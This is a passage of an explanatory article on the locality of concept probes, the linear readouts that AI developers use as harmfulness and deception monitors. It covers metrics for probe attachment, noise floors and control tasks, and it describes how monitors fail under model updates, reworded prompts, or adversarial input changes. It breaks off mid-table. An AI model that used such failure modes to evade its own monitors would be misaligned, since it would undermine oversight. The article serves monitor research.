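# Locality of Concept Probes: Whether a Readout Stays Tied to the Intended Features of a Neural Network under Small Changes

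## What is a concept probe, and what does it mean for it to stay attached?

A concept probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a concept such as harmfulness or deception from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers use probes to study what a network represents, and AI companies have begun to use them as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind runs probes on its Gemini models to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. Engineers fit a probe to one network with one set of examples, but the developer later compresses or retrains the network, and users write in ways the examples did not cover. A probe's locality is how well it keeps reading only the feature its makers intended when such changes are small.

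Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace the first probes to language-processing research in 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to the output of each layer of several image-recognition networks to predict the same classes as the network itself. They compared these probes to thermometers placed throughout a system to measure it without influencing it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, posted in 2017 and published in 2018, let the user choose the concept. Someone interested in stripes collects striped images and random ones, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector" for stripes, and Kim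 and colleagues used it to measure how strongly a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes. Because even a random collection of images yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose results were inconsistent.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation.

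Most probes on language models take their activations from the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a channel through which all the layers communicate. It starts as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token alone. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have written:

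activation at layer *l* = activation at layer *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the vector at a single position. Because of attention, the activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt, and many probes read only that activation. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

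Work on linear probes assumes that a network stores a feature, such as whether a statement is true, as a direction in this space, and that the feature is more strongly present the further the activation extends along that direction. The network does not have to use any particular direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A probe that was not rotated too would then read something else. A probe is therefore tied to the coordinates of one particular network, and whether it still reads the same feature after that network changes has to be tested by experiment.

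### How a probe learns

Training starts with labelled examples, some with the concept and some without. The engineer runs each one through the model and records the activation *h* at a chosen layer. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model. The probe itself consists of a weight vector *w*, with one weight for each entry of the activation, and a single number *b*, the offset. Its score is

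score = *w*·*h* + *b*

where *w*·*h* means: multiply the entries pairwise and add up the products. If activations had only two entries, a probe with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1 would give the activation (3, 1) a score of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the activation (1, 2) a score of 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. When the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe reports the concept. All this costs very little, since the model has computed the activations anyway, whereas a second language model that checked every conversation could double the bill.

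A probe's training examples affect what it learns to detect. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained a deception probe using 306 true facts. They showed each fact to the model twice, once after an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after an instruction describing it as deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each fact so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe received activations only from the words of the fact, which are identical in both versions. If it had also received activations from the instruction, it could have scored perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive".

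There are two usual ways to find *w*. Logistic regression converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1, and adjusts *w* and *b* step by step to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the labels. The difference-of-means method computes *w* directly, by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. This method leaves *b* to be set afterwards. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) puts the boundary halfway between the two class means, while *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps the difference-of-means direction and fits only *b* by logistic regression.

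The two methods can give different directions even on clean data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. Suppose a network stores truth along the direction (1, 0), as +1 or −1, and stores a second feature, such as how formal the sentence is, along (1, 1). Formality varies a good deal but is unrelated to truth, so it averages out and the difference of means points along (1, 0), the network's own direction for truth. Logistic regression gives (1, −1) instead, because formality contributes 1 − 1 = 0 along that direction and the two classes separate cleanly. This advantage lasts only as long as formality keeps the same direction. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, difference-of-means probes classified about as well as logistic regression, and pushing activations along the difference-of-means direction did more to change the model's judgements of true and false. Bajwa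 and Poesio found that logistic regression was better for detecting deception and high-stakes situations while the difference of means was better for steering the model, and that the order was reversed for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

### Threshold, false-positive rate and AUC

Suppose a harmfulness probe gives three harmful prompts the scores 3.1, 2.4 and 0.9, and four harmless prompts the scores 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 and −1.8. A monitor with a threshold of 1 flags two of the harmful prompts and one of the harmless ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 25%. A threshold of 2 would lower this rate to zero and still flag the same two harmful prompts.

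AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The seven prompts make twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.9 and the harmless prompt scores 1.2, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

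AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing probes whose scores lie on different scales. Bajwa and Poesio chose it for that reason. For the same reason, AUC doesn't detect some failures. If all seven scores rise by 1, the AUC is still 0.92, but at the old threshold of 1 the monitor now flags two of the four harmless prompts. Anyone who runs a monitor has to pick a threshold, and a bad one can flag harmless users. Kramár and colleagues picked theirs by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms.

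### Predicting a concept and reading a feature

A high AUC shows that a probe's scores correlate with the labels, but not which feature of the network produces those scores. Researchers differ on how much to infer from a probe's success. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, treat a probe that separates, for example, snake pictures from other pictures as evidence that the network has learned the concept "snake". Sharkey and colleagues are more cautious because a probe detects correlations, and so can succeed on activations that play no part in how the network uses the concept, if the network uses it at all.

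A user might ask a chatbot how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a computer program. The request is harmless, but it contains the word "kill". In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but they wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of safe prompts that, like this one, contained alarming words.

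Suppose the network has one feature for alarming words and another for harmful intent. In the training data the two nearly always occur together, so a probe that reads the words, the intent or any blend of the two will do about equally well, and nothing in the training procedure favours the intent. The difference shows only when one feature occurs without the other, as with the programmer with the stuck process, or a person who plans something terrible in mild language. Probes on image networks have the same problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes without any examples of the target concept, using only images that an earlier probe had wrongly classified as showing it. These probes averaged 74% accuracy over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing.

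### Attachment and locality

The intended feature is the internal variable that a probe's makers want it to read. A probe is attached in a given model if its score moves with the intended feature and not with other features. For example, a harmfulness probe attached to intent would change its score if only the intent changed, but not if only the vocabulary changed. This definition assumes that the network has such a variable, which it may not.

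Locality is the degree to which a probe stays attached to its intended features across small changes to the model or its inputs. It depends on the kind of change, so a probe may stay attached much better when engineers compress the model than when they retrain it. Steady accuracy doesn't establish locality, because a probe meant to detect intent might stay 98% accurate through a dozen updates by responding to alarming words, without ever having been attached to intent.

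The literature has no agreed metric for locality in this sense. The definition combines two properties that researchers have so far measured separately. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues study "concept alignment", the degree to which a probe's direction captures the intended concept. This is close to attachment, but they examine one fixed network. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measures whether frozen probes, trained on one version of a model and applied unchanged to another, stay accurate. This is close to locality, but it doesn't identify the feature that the accuracy depends on.

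A monitor needs locality because its developers test it on one version of the model, then rely on it for later versions and untested prompts. They are assuming that the representation stays stable, an assumption Duan calls an "implicit contract". If the representation changes, the monitor still produces a score for every prompt, with no error message to show that the scores have lost their meaning.

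The word "locality" has other uses in neighbouring fields. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean that a concept depends on only part of the input, so a predictor of "red fruit" should depend on the pixels of the fruit and not on those of the bowl. In model editing, where engineers alter a single fact stored in a model, locality means that the edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged. Both uses, like the locality of probes, require that irrelevant things have no effect, but they apply to different objects.

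### Which changes count as small

Some small changes affect the input, such as a typo, a rewording, or a switch from the language of a textbook to that of a patient. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), more than 40% of real user inputs to language models contain typing errors or grammatical noise. An edit is a fair test of locality only if it leaves the intended feature unchanged. Deleting "process" from "how to kill a Python process" is also a small edit, but the question may then be about a snake, so the score of a probe attached to intent could rightly change.

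Other changes happen to the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Quantization stores them with fewer bits so that the model takes fewer computing resources to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter. Engineers can keep the adapter separate, merge it into the original weights, or combine it with a quantized model, which is called QLoRA. Duan tested twelve such updates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes that when a frozen probe loses accuracy after an update, the model may still encode the concept even though the old probe no longer reads it reliably.

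The least visible changes are in the arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and graphics processors order their sums differently depending on how many prompts they process at once (the batch size). As a result, the activations can change even when the weights and the prompt stay the same. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) found that changing only the batch size shifted the activations at the end of a prompt by roughly 0.5% to 1.3% of their length, depending on the model, in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. In float16, which keeps three more binary digits of precision, the shift was about eight times smaller.

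One of these kinds of change can cause another. When a model generates text, a rounding difference sometimes changes which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, a different batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of the texts, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the texts differed between the two runs. Once the texts differ, a probe that reads them gets different input in each run, so comparing its scores measures the effect of the different words as well as the rounding.

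## How can locality be defined and measured?

There is no standard metric for the locality of a probe. The closest metrics that use the term "locality" come from Raman and colleagues, who study concept bottleneck models. These models predict concepts that people can understand, then predict a label from those concepts alone. The metrics measure how much a concept prediction changes when parts of an image change and the network stays fixed. Duan's benchmark instead changes the network and keeps the test prompts fixed. Combining the two approaches is a workable way to measure locality.

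### Three quantities

Take a model M, a probe trained on M, and a family of changes, such as typos in the prompt or rounding of the weights. Let ε be the size of a change, with ε = 0 for no change at all, and write *h*<sub>ε</sub>(*x*) for the activation that input *x* produces after a change of size ε. The probe is frozen, so *w* and *b* keep their original values:

score<sub>ε</sub>(*x*) = *w*·*h*<sub>ε</sub>(*x*) + *b*

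Let *z* be the intended variable, for example whether the user means harm. Three quantities, each a function of ε, then describe the probe.

- **Change in AUC:** the probe's AUC after a change of size ε minus its AUC before, on the same held-out examples.
- **Response:** the share of cases in which the probe's verdict follows when *z* alone changes.
- **Leakage:** the share of cases in which the verdict follows when something other than *z* changes and *z* stays the same.

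A perfectly attached probe has a response of 1 and a leakage of 0. A probe has high locality if its response and leakage stay close to these values as ε grows. Measuring the change in AUC requires only labelled examples. Response and leakage are harder to measure because they require pairs of cases that differ in exactly one respect. Researchers create these pairs by rewriting prompts or by intervening directly on the activations.

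Leakage also depends on what is changed outside the intended feature and on who chooses the change. Raman and colleagues made simple images of squares and triangles in which the shape at one place gave no hint about the shape at another, and a seven-layer network learned to name every shape correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, masking the shape in question moved the network's prediction by 0.500 on average, while masking an unrelated shape moved it by only 0.052, so the network hardly leaked by this test. But when an algorithm searched for the most damaging change to the pixels outside the shape, the prediction moved by 1.000, the maximum possible. An average over ordinary changes is a suitable measure for a monitor whose users write naturally, but the worst case matters if users are trying to fool it.

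The averages also looked poor on photographs of birds, where masking the relevant part of the bird changed the predictions by 0.113 and masking an irrelevant part changed them by 0.107. The network could still predict the tail's color when the tail was masked, because it inferred the color from the body or head.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, formally define a related fault. They call one concept's vector "entangled" with a second concept if every example that has the second concept scores higher along the vector than every example that lacks it. For instance, a vector labelled "striped" might also encode "red". Under this definition, a single exception means the vector is not entangled, whereas leakage can be partial. The definition also compares different images with each other. If most of the red objects in the test images happen to be striped,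 red images will score higher even on a vector that encodes only stripes. The definition of leakage holds *z* fixed to avoid this problem. In a skin-cancer task, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negative examples could substantially alter what a vector meant, so two probes with the same name and the same positive examples may leak differently.

### Three probes that stability cannot sort

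Suppose *z* is +1 or −1 equally often, and a cue *c*, such as alarming vocabulary, agrees with *z* in 95% of cases. Probe A reads *z*, probe B reads *c*, and probe C gives the same score to every input. A rewording of the prompts then leaves *z* unchanged but flips *c* in a random 20% of cases.

Probe A is right every time, before and after. Probe B starts at 95%. After the rewording it is right when the cue agreed with *z* and stayed put, or when the cue disagreed and then flipped:

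0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.76 + 0.01 = 77%

Probe C is right half the time whatever happens.

| Probe | Reads | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after rewording | Response | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *z* | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| B | *c* | 95% | 77% | 0 | 1 |
| C | nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy of A and C doesn't change at all, so stability alone cannot distinguish the ideal probe, A, from the useless one, C, but the response can. Requiring a minimum accuracy would also have excluded C, but not B, which stays at 95% under any change that leaves the cue intact. B has a response of 0 and a leakage of 1 whether or not the prompts are reworded.

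Even a well-attached probe can keep the same accuracy while many of its verdicts change. If an update turns 30 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 30 wrong verdicts into correct ones out of 1,000 prompts, accuracy stays the same although 60 verdicts have changed. As Khatri points out, the change in accuracy gives only a lower bound on the number of flipped predictions. The same problem arises with compressed language models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) separates capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, such as the share of answers that switch between right and wrong in either direction. The change in AUC is a difference between two values of a capability metric, so it makes sense to count the probe's flipped verdicts as well.

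### Why a curve says more than one number

Most probes probably sit somewhere between A and B. Let probe D have the score *z* + 0.5*c* and a threshold of 0. The weight on *z* is larger, so the verdict always follows *z*, and D has a response of 1 and a leakage of 0. Then suppose that fine-tuning gradually weakens the network's signal for *z*, so that the score becomes

(1 − ε)*z* + 0.5*c*

D's verdicts don't change until ε reaches 0.5. Just beyond that point, the cue outweighs *z*, the response falls from 1 to 0, and the leakage rises from 0 to 1, so D now behaves like B. The usual metrics barely change. At ε = 0.6 the accuracy is still 95%, because the cue is usually right. The AUC is 0.9975, because D misorders a pair only when both the positive and the negative example have a misleading cue, which happens in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of pairs.

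A single test at ε = 0.4 would have found nothing wrong with D, and a single test at ε = 0.6 would not have shown that D was ever tied to *z*. A curve across values of ε shows where D stops being tied to it. Recording how far the score moves, as well as whether the verdict flips, also helps. Changing *z* moves D's score by 2 at the start and by 1.2 at ε = 0.4, while changing the cue moves it by 1 throughout, so the shrinking gap is visible well before any verdict changes.

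Compressed language models also show a similar pattern in their own outputs, where a rule that holds for small changes can fail for larger ones. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared models with copies whose weights had fewer bits, and counted how often the most likely next token changed. For small changes, the count followed a regular rule. At 2 bits per weight, between 94% and 100% of the choices changed and the rule broke down. Although these are the model's choices rather than a probe's, they are a good reason not to extrapolate from one mild compression to a harsher one. To summarize a probe's locality in a single number, one could report the largest tested ε up to which the response stays above one threshold and the leakage stays below another. An engineer could then check whether a planned update is smaller than this ε.

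### How large is a change?

All of this assumes that ε has a scale. There are several candidates, and they can rank the same two changes in opposite orders.

The easiest measure of a weight change is the weight norm, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the new and old weights. It requires no test inputs, but it treats all weights alike, although some affect the network's behavior much more than others. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, trained an image classifier from three random starting points. The weights of the three networks moved further and further apart, while their outputs followed nearly the same path through the early part of training. In a comparison of successive passes through the training data, the distance in weights was negatively correlated with the distance in outputs for most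 of training. Measuring the distance in outputs took little computation, since a few hundred examples usually gave an estimate within a few percent.

For a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token. Let *p* be the probabilities before the change and *q* those after it. Two common distances between them are

total variation = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

KL divergence = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

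where the sums run over all tokens. Suppose two tokens start with a probability of 0.5 each. If a change moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is 0.10 and the KL divergence 0.020. A change twice as large, to 0.7 and 0.3, doubles the total variation to 0.20 but raises the KL divergence to 0.087, more than four times as much. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. So the same results would give curves of different shapes depending on which distance is on the horizontal axis, and "twice the KL" does not mean "twice the change".

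Felicio tested how each distance relates to changes in a model's decisions, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of next-token choices that changed was typically about 1.05 times the total variation, so a total variation of 0.10 meant that roughly 10% of choices changed. Estimating this share from KL required taking the square root and applying a conversion factor that varied fourfold between models and texts. The factor varied partly because KL is an average over tokens, and in some texts a few tokens account for most of it. Felicio also compared pairs of compression methods, each tested on a different model and text, whose rates of changed choices differed by at least 10%. KL was lower for the method that changed more choices in 11% of pairs, and total variation was lower for that method in 1%.

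That supports using total variation, but a different distance can be better for predicting a different outcome. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how to predict forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns a new task. They trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothes, trained it further on only the digits, and measured how much it forgot about the clothes. For each of several measures of change, they then fitted a curve to the forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

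| Measure of the change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old model to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new model to old | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 norm | 0.34 |

In this test KL beat total variation, and both did much better than distances between weights or activations. The fit for KL weakened to 0.71 with large language models, and KL did worse in later tests. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, training methods and datasets, equivalent to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlations were moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, where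 models with higher KL sometimes forgot less. Each correlation was calculated from only six points, so the negative ones may be due to chance.

Forgetting also differs from probe failure in that it shows in a network's outputs, so it's not surprising that distances between outputs predict it best. A probe reads activations, which can change while the outputs stay the same, as in the rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe. The low rank of activation distance in Shenfeld and colleagues' table is therefore only weak evidence about how well it predicts probe failure.

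The usual way to compare activations is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations for the same input. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This is closer to what the probe receives than any distance between outputs, but it ignores changes in length. If an update doubled the length of every activation, all the cosines would be 1, yet *w*·*h* would double and some scores could cross the threshold. Even a cosine of 0.99 between two activations of equal length means a displacement of 14% of that length. Whether that displacement harms the probe depends on how much of it lies along *w*.

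The obvious way to measure a change to the input is to count the edits, such as mistyped characters or replaced words. The count is easy to interpret and requires no access to the model. But the number of edits can be a poor guide to their effect, since changing one letter turns "now safe" into "not safe", while a long paraphrase may preserve the meaning. Counts are therefore best compared within one kind of edit, such as typos with typos.

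No single measure is sufficient. For a weight update, total variation and activation cosine together would at least distinguish a model that behaves differently from one that behaves the same but stores information differently. A change that is small by both measures is small in a fairly strong sense.

### The noise floor: how much a probe varies without any change

A probe retrained on a fresh sample of examples comes out slightly different, even if the model is the same. The size of this variation is the noise floor. It matters most when researchers compare a frozen probe with an own probe, one trained afresh on the updated model, because the two differ partly through the model's change and partly through retraining noise. This noise affects the frozen probe's change in AUC less directly. Different training examples would have produced a different frozen probe, which might have lost more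 or less AUC. Duan allows for this by training five probes in each setting, each on a different 85% of the training examples.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the examples of a concept fixed, because labelled examples are hard to obtain, and varied the number *N* of random examples that serve as the contrast. They proved that, under mild conditions, the vector approaches a limit as *N* grows and its variance falls as 1/*N*, so doubling *N* reduces the typical distance from the limit by about 30%. In experiments, they trained 50 vectors at each of several values of *N* between 10 and 300 and summed the variances of the vector's entries. The 1/*N* rule held approximately for images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text. It also held for every training method they tried, though the difference of means gave the most stable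 vectors for a given amount of computing time. The limit depends on the fixed concept examples, so adding random examples cannot correct for poorly chosen concept examples.

A quantity computed from a vector can remain variable even when the vector itself stabilizes. Kim and colleagues measure how much "zebra" depends on stripes as the share of zebra images for which a small step along the stripes vector raises the zebra score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this share often stopped falling as *N* grew. They attribute this largely to borderline images, for which the step has almost no effect, so tiny differences between vectors can change whether they count. Averaging over several independently trained vectors reduced the variance. Response and leakage are also shares of yes-or-no outcomes, and prompts that score close to the threshold could cause the same problem, which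 is another reason to average these measures over several probes.

A probe can have a high AUC even when its direction is very noisy. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, generated pairs of stories for 1,036 concepts and their opposites, such as honesty and deception, and computed difference-of-means vectors in three families of language models. With 8 stories per side, the vectors separated new stories well, with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93 across models. But two vectors for the same concept, made from different stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, an angle of more than 60 degrees. With 128 stories per side, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93 and the AUC was 0.985 to 0.997.

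These cosines fit the 1/*N* rule closely. If each vector is a true direction plus random error whose variance falls as 1/*N*, two independent vectors should have a cosine of about

1 / (1 + *r*/*N*)

where *r* expresses how noisy the concept is. The cosines at 8 stories imply an *r* between 9 and 12.5, and putting those values back into the formula predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, just what Scherbakov and colleagues measured. At 500 stories the formula predicts about 0.98, and they measured 0.994 to 0.995. The likely reason for the surplus is that in this last comparison they kept each story together with its matched opposite, so that some of the random error cancelled out.

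Suppose an engineer trains a probe on 128 stories per side, fine-tunes the model, trains a second probe on the same number of new stories, and finds a cosine of 0.92 between the two. This is no evidence that the concept's direction has moved, because two probes trained on the untouched model would agree no better. The floor also differs between concepts, and some that matter for safety are among the noisiest. Scherbakov and colleagues found truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization in the slowest-settling 5% of pairs in every model. Vectors settled more slowly when the stories for a concept and its opposite used similar words. The vectors also depended on which language model wrote the stories. The typical cosine between vectors built from two models' stories was about 0.87, even though each vector classified the other set of stories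 almost perfectly. The floor should therefore include whatever would differ if another team built the probe.

The floor is lower for AUC. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent whether an answer is correct, repeated its classification experiments with several random seeds. The standard deviation of the probes' AUC was below 0.02 in ten of eleven models, but it reached about 0.20 in two models when the probes were transferred to another dataset. A difference of 0.1 in AUC between two independently trained probes could therefore be due to chance on a new dataset, though it would be well above the usual variation on the original one.

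An earlier proposal tried to put accuracy and direction into one number. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, were interested in image networks for uses such as automated driving. They trained the vector for a concept several times and defined its stability as

stability = separability × consistency

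Separability is the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both misses and false alarms, and consistency is the average cosine between the repeated vectors. Checking both improves on checking accuracy alone, but their product doesn't show which one is low. An F1 score of 0.9 with a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.36, and so does 0.6 with 0.6. The metric also covers only one fixed network, so it measures the noise floor rather than locality.

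A further test is to retrain the network as well as the probe. Konz and colleagues trained 20 copies of an image classifier from different random seeds and fitted new probes to each for two concepts, snakes and transitions from fine to coarse texture. At a given layer, the probes for a concept typically reached similar accuracy in every copy. Accuracy also held up when they removed the 10,000 images that had mattered most for the concept and retrained the classifiers. They did not compare the probes' directions, because each training run may arrange its activations in different coordinates. The result suggests that probes can learn these concepts despite differences between training runs. It provides little evidence about frozen probes, since every network got its own. The test for the texture concept also used only 20 images, so a single image shifted the accuracy by five percentage points.

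Many experiments do not measure the floor, which is how much probes trained on the original model differ from one another. Khatri retrained every probe on the same stored activations and got identical results, which ruled out the training procedure as a source of the differences between runs. But Khatri kept the random seed fixed and did not measure how much the probes would have varied under another seed, so the effect of rounding cannot be compared with the effect of retraining. Researchers can measure the floor by training perhaps ten probes on the original model, each on a different sample of examples, and plotting the curves of all three quantities for each probe. A change of size ε has a demonstrable effect where the curves have moved, as a group, by more than they differ from one another.

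## How can one tell which internal feature a probe reads?

A test of locality has to begin by establishing which feature the probe reads in the unchanged model, because a probe can only stay tied to a feature it already reads. Weaker checks only rule out that the probe memorized its answers, or show that the wording of the prompts would have been enough to produce the same answers. Stronger checks use examples on which two candidate features would give different answers, or intervene in the network.

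### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorizing. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set and used that label wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by learning each word's label separately. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

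On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its extra 0.1 points of accuracy are poor evidence about ELMo's representations. On the second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer.

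Later work criticized the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, which makes the task trivial and unlike natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), probing a model through prompts scored 74.48% on a control task. By that measure it was the least selective method compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that activations contain no information about the random labels, which is false if activations encode which word is present, because the word determines the label.

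Control tasks also suit some concepts better than others. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that it is unclear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences, and the harmfulness of a prompt is such a property. Concept probes can memorize their training data. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had far more activation entries than training images, and their probes fitted the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. Testing on held-out examples exposes such memorizing, but neither this nor a control task would expose a harmfulness probe that reads alarming words, because that probe has learned a real regularity.

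### Text-only baselines

If a classifier given only the text does as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it reads anything deeper than the text. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short phrases, on the same datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts as their probes. The classifiers were between 84% and 100% accurate, mostly above 95%, compared with over 98% for the probes.

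This result doesn't show what the probes read, since a probe that read intent would also have scored well. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions, depending on the model and the collection. When GPT-4o then reworded two of the harmless collections to remove the typical phrasing of the malicious prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the reworded prompts as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words.

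The rewording experiment is weaker evidence than the replacement experiment because all the reworded prompts were harmless. A probe that labelled every unfamiliar prompt harmless would have scored 100%, and some of the probes in the same paper nearly did this. One, trained on Llama 3.1 70B, was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts from its own collections and 94.6% accurate on a new collection of harmless prompts, but it caught only 0.5% and 0.4% of the prompts in two new malicious collections. Rewording the harmful prompts too would have shown whether the probes could still detect harm without the usual phrasing.

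### Probes trained on the wrong thing

Accuracy is also a poor guide to which feature an image probe reads. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately built misaligned probes for ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, by training them only on an ordinary probe's false alarms. These probes were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones and pointed in similar directions. The average cosine between the two kinds was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

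Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that the ordinary probes owe much of their accuracy to features that only accompany the object. They are probably right, but the overlap may make that share look larger than it is. For example, a "horse" probe could wrongly flag an image of a cow, and a misaligned probe trained on cows would learn about legs and fur, which horses also have.

They propose three classes of metric to replace plain accuracy. For hard accuracy, they test the probe on images whose backgrounds they have replaced with random scenes. The ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Probes trained on outlines of the objects were worse on normal images, at 63.3%, but fell only to 59.0%. Part of the drop may come from the network. If ResNet50 has trouble recognizing a horse in an odd setting, a probe that reads only its "horse" feature will fail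 too.

Activations in an image network are laid out in a grid over the picture, so a linear probe's output splits into a contribution from each position. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline. It was 0.161 for ordinary probes and 0.231 for probes trained on outlines. Maps of these contributions also revealed shortcuts, such as a "building" probe that relied heavily on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky.

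The third metric, augmentation robustness, measures how much the probe responds to changes that leave the concept alone, such as flipping the image, removing its color, adding noise or replacing the background. If the change moves the activation by Δ*h*, and the probe's direction *w* has length 1, then

*R* = 1 − average of |*w*·Δ*h*| / ‖Δ*h*‖

where ‖Δ*h*‖ is the length of the movement. *R* is 1 if the activation always moves at right angles to the probe's direction and 0 if it moves only along it. Ordinary probes scored 0.989 for flips and 0.938 for new backgrounds.

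High values are to be expected here, because almost any two directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The layer has about 100,000 entries, so a random direction would score about 0.997. By this measure, the ordinary probe is roughly 25 times as sensitive to the background as a random direction. A random direction is useless as a probe, so *R*, like leakage, should be reported with a measure of response.

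More training images made the ordinary probes more accurate on both normal and altered images, but did not help difference-of-means probes. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one picture of a horse on a beach barely changes the average that a difference-of-means probe uses, whereas logistic regression can shift its boundary to classify that picture correctly.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

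When two targets agree on every training example, more training data of the same kind cannot separate them. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu studied this with a game in which the system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
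|---|---|---|
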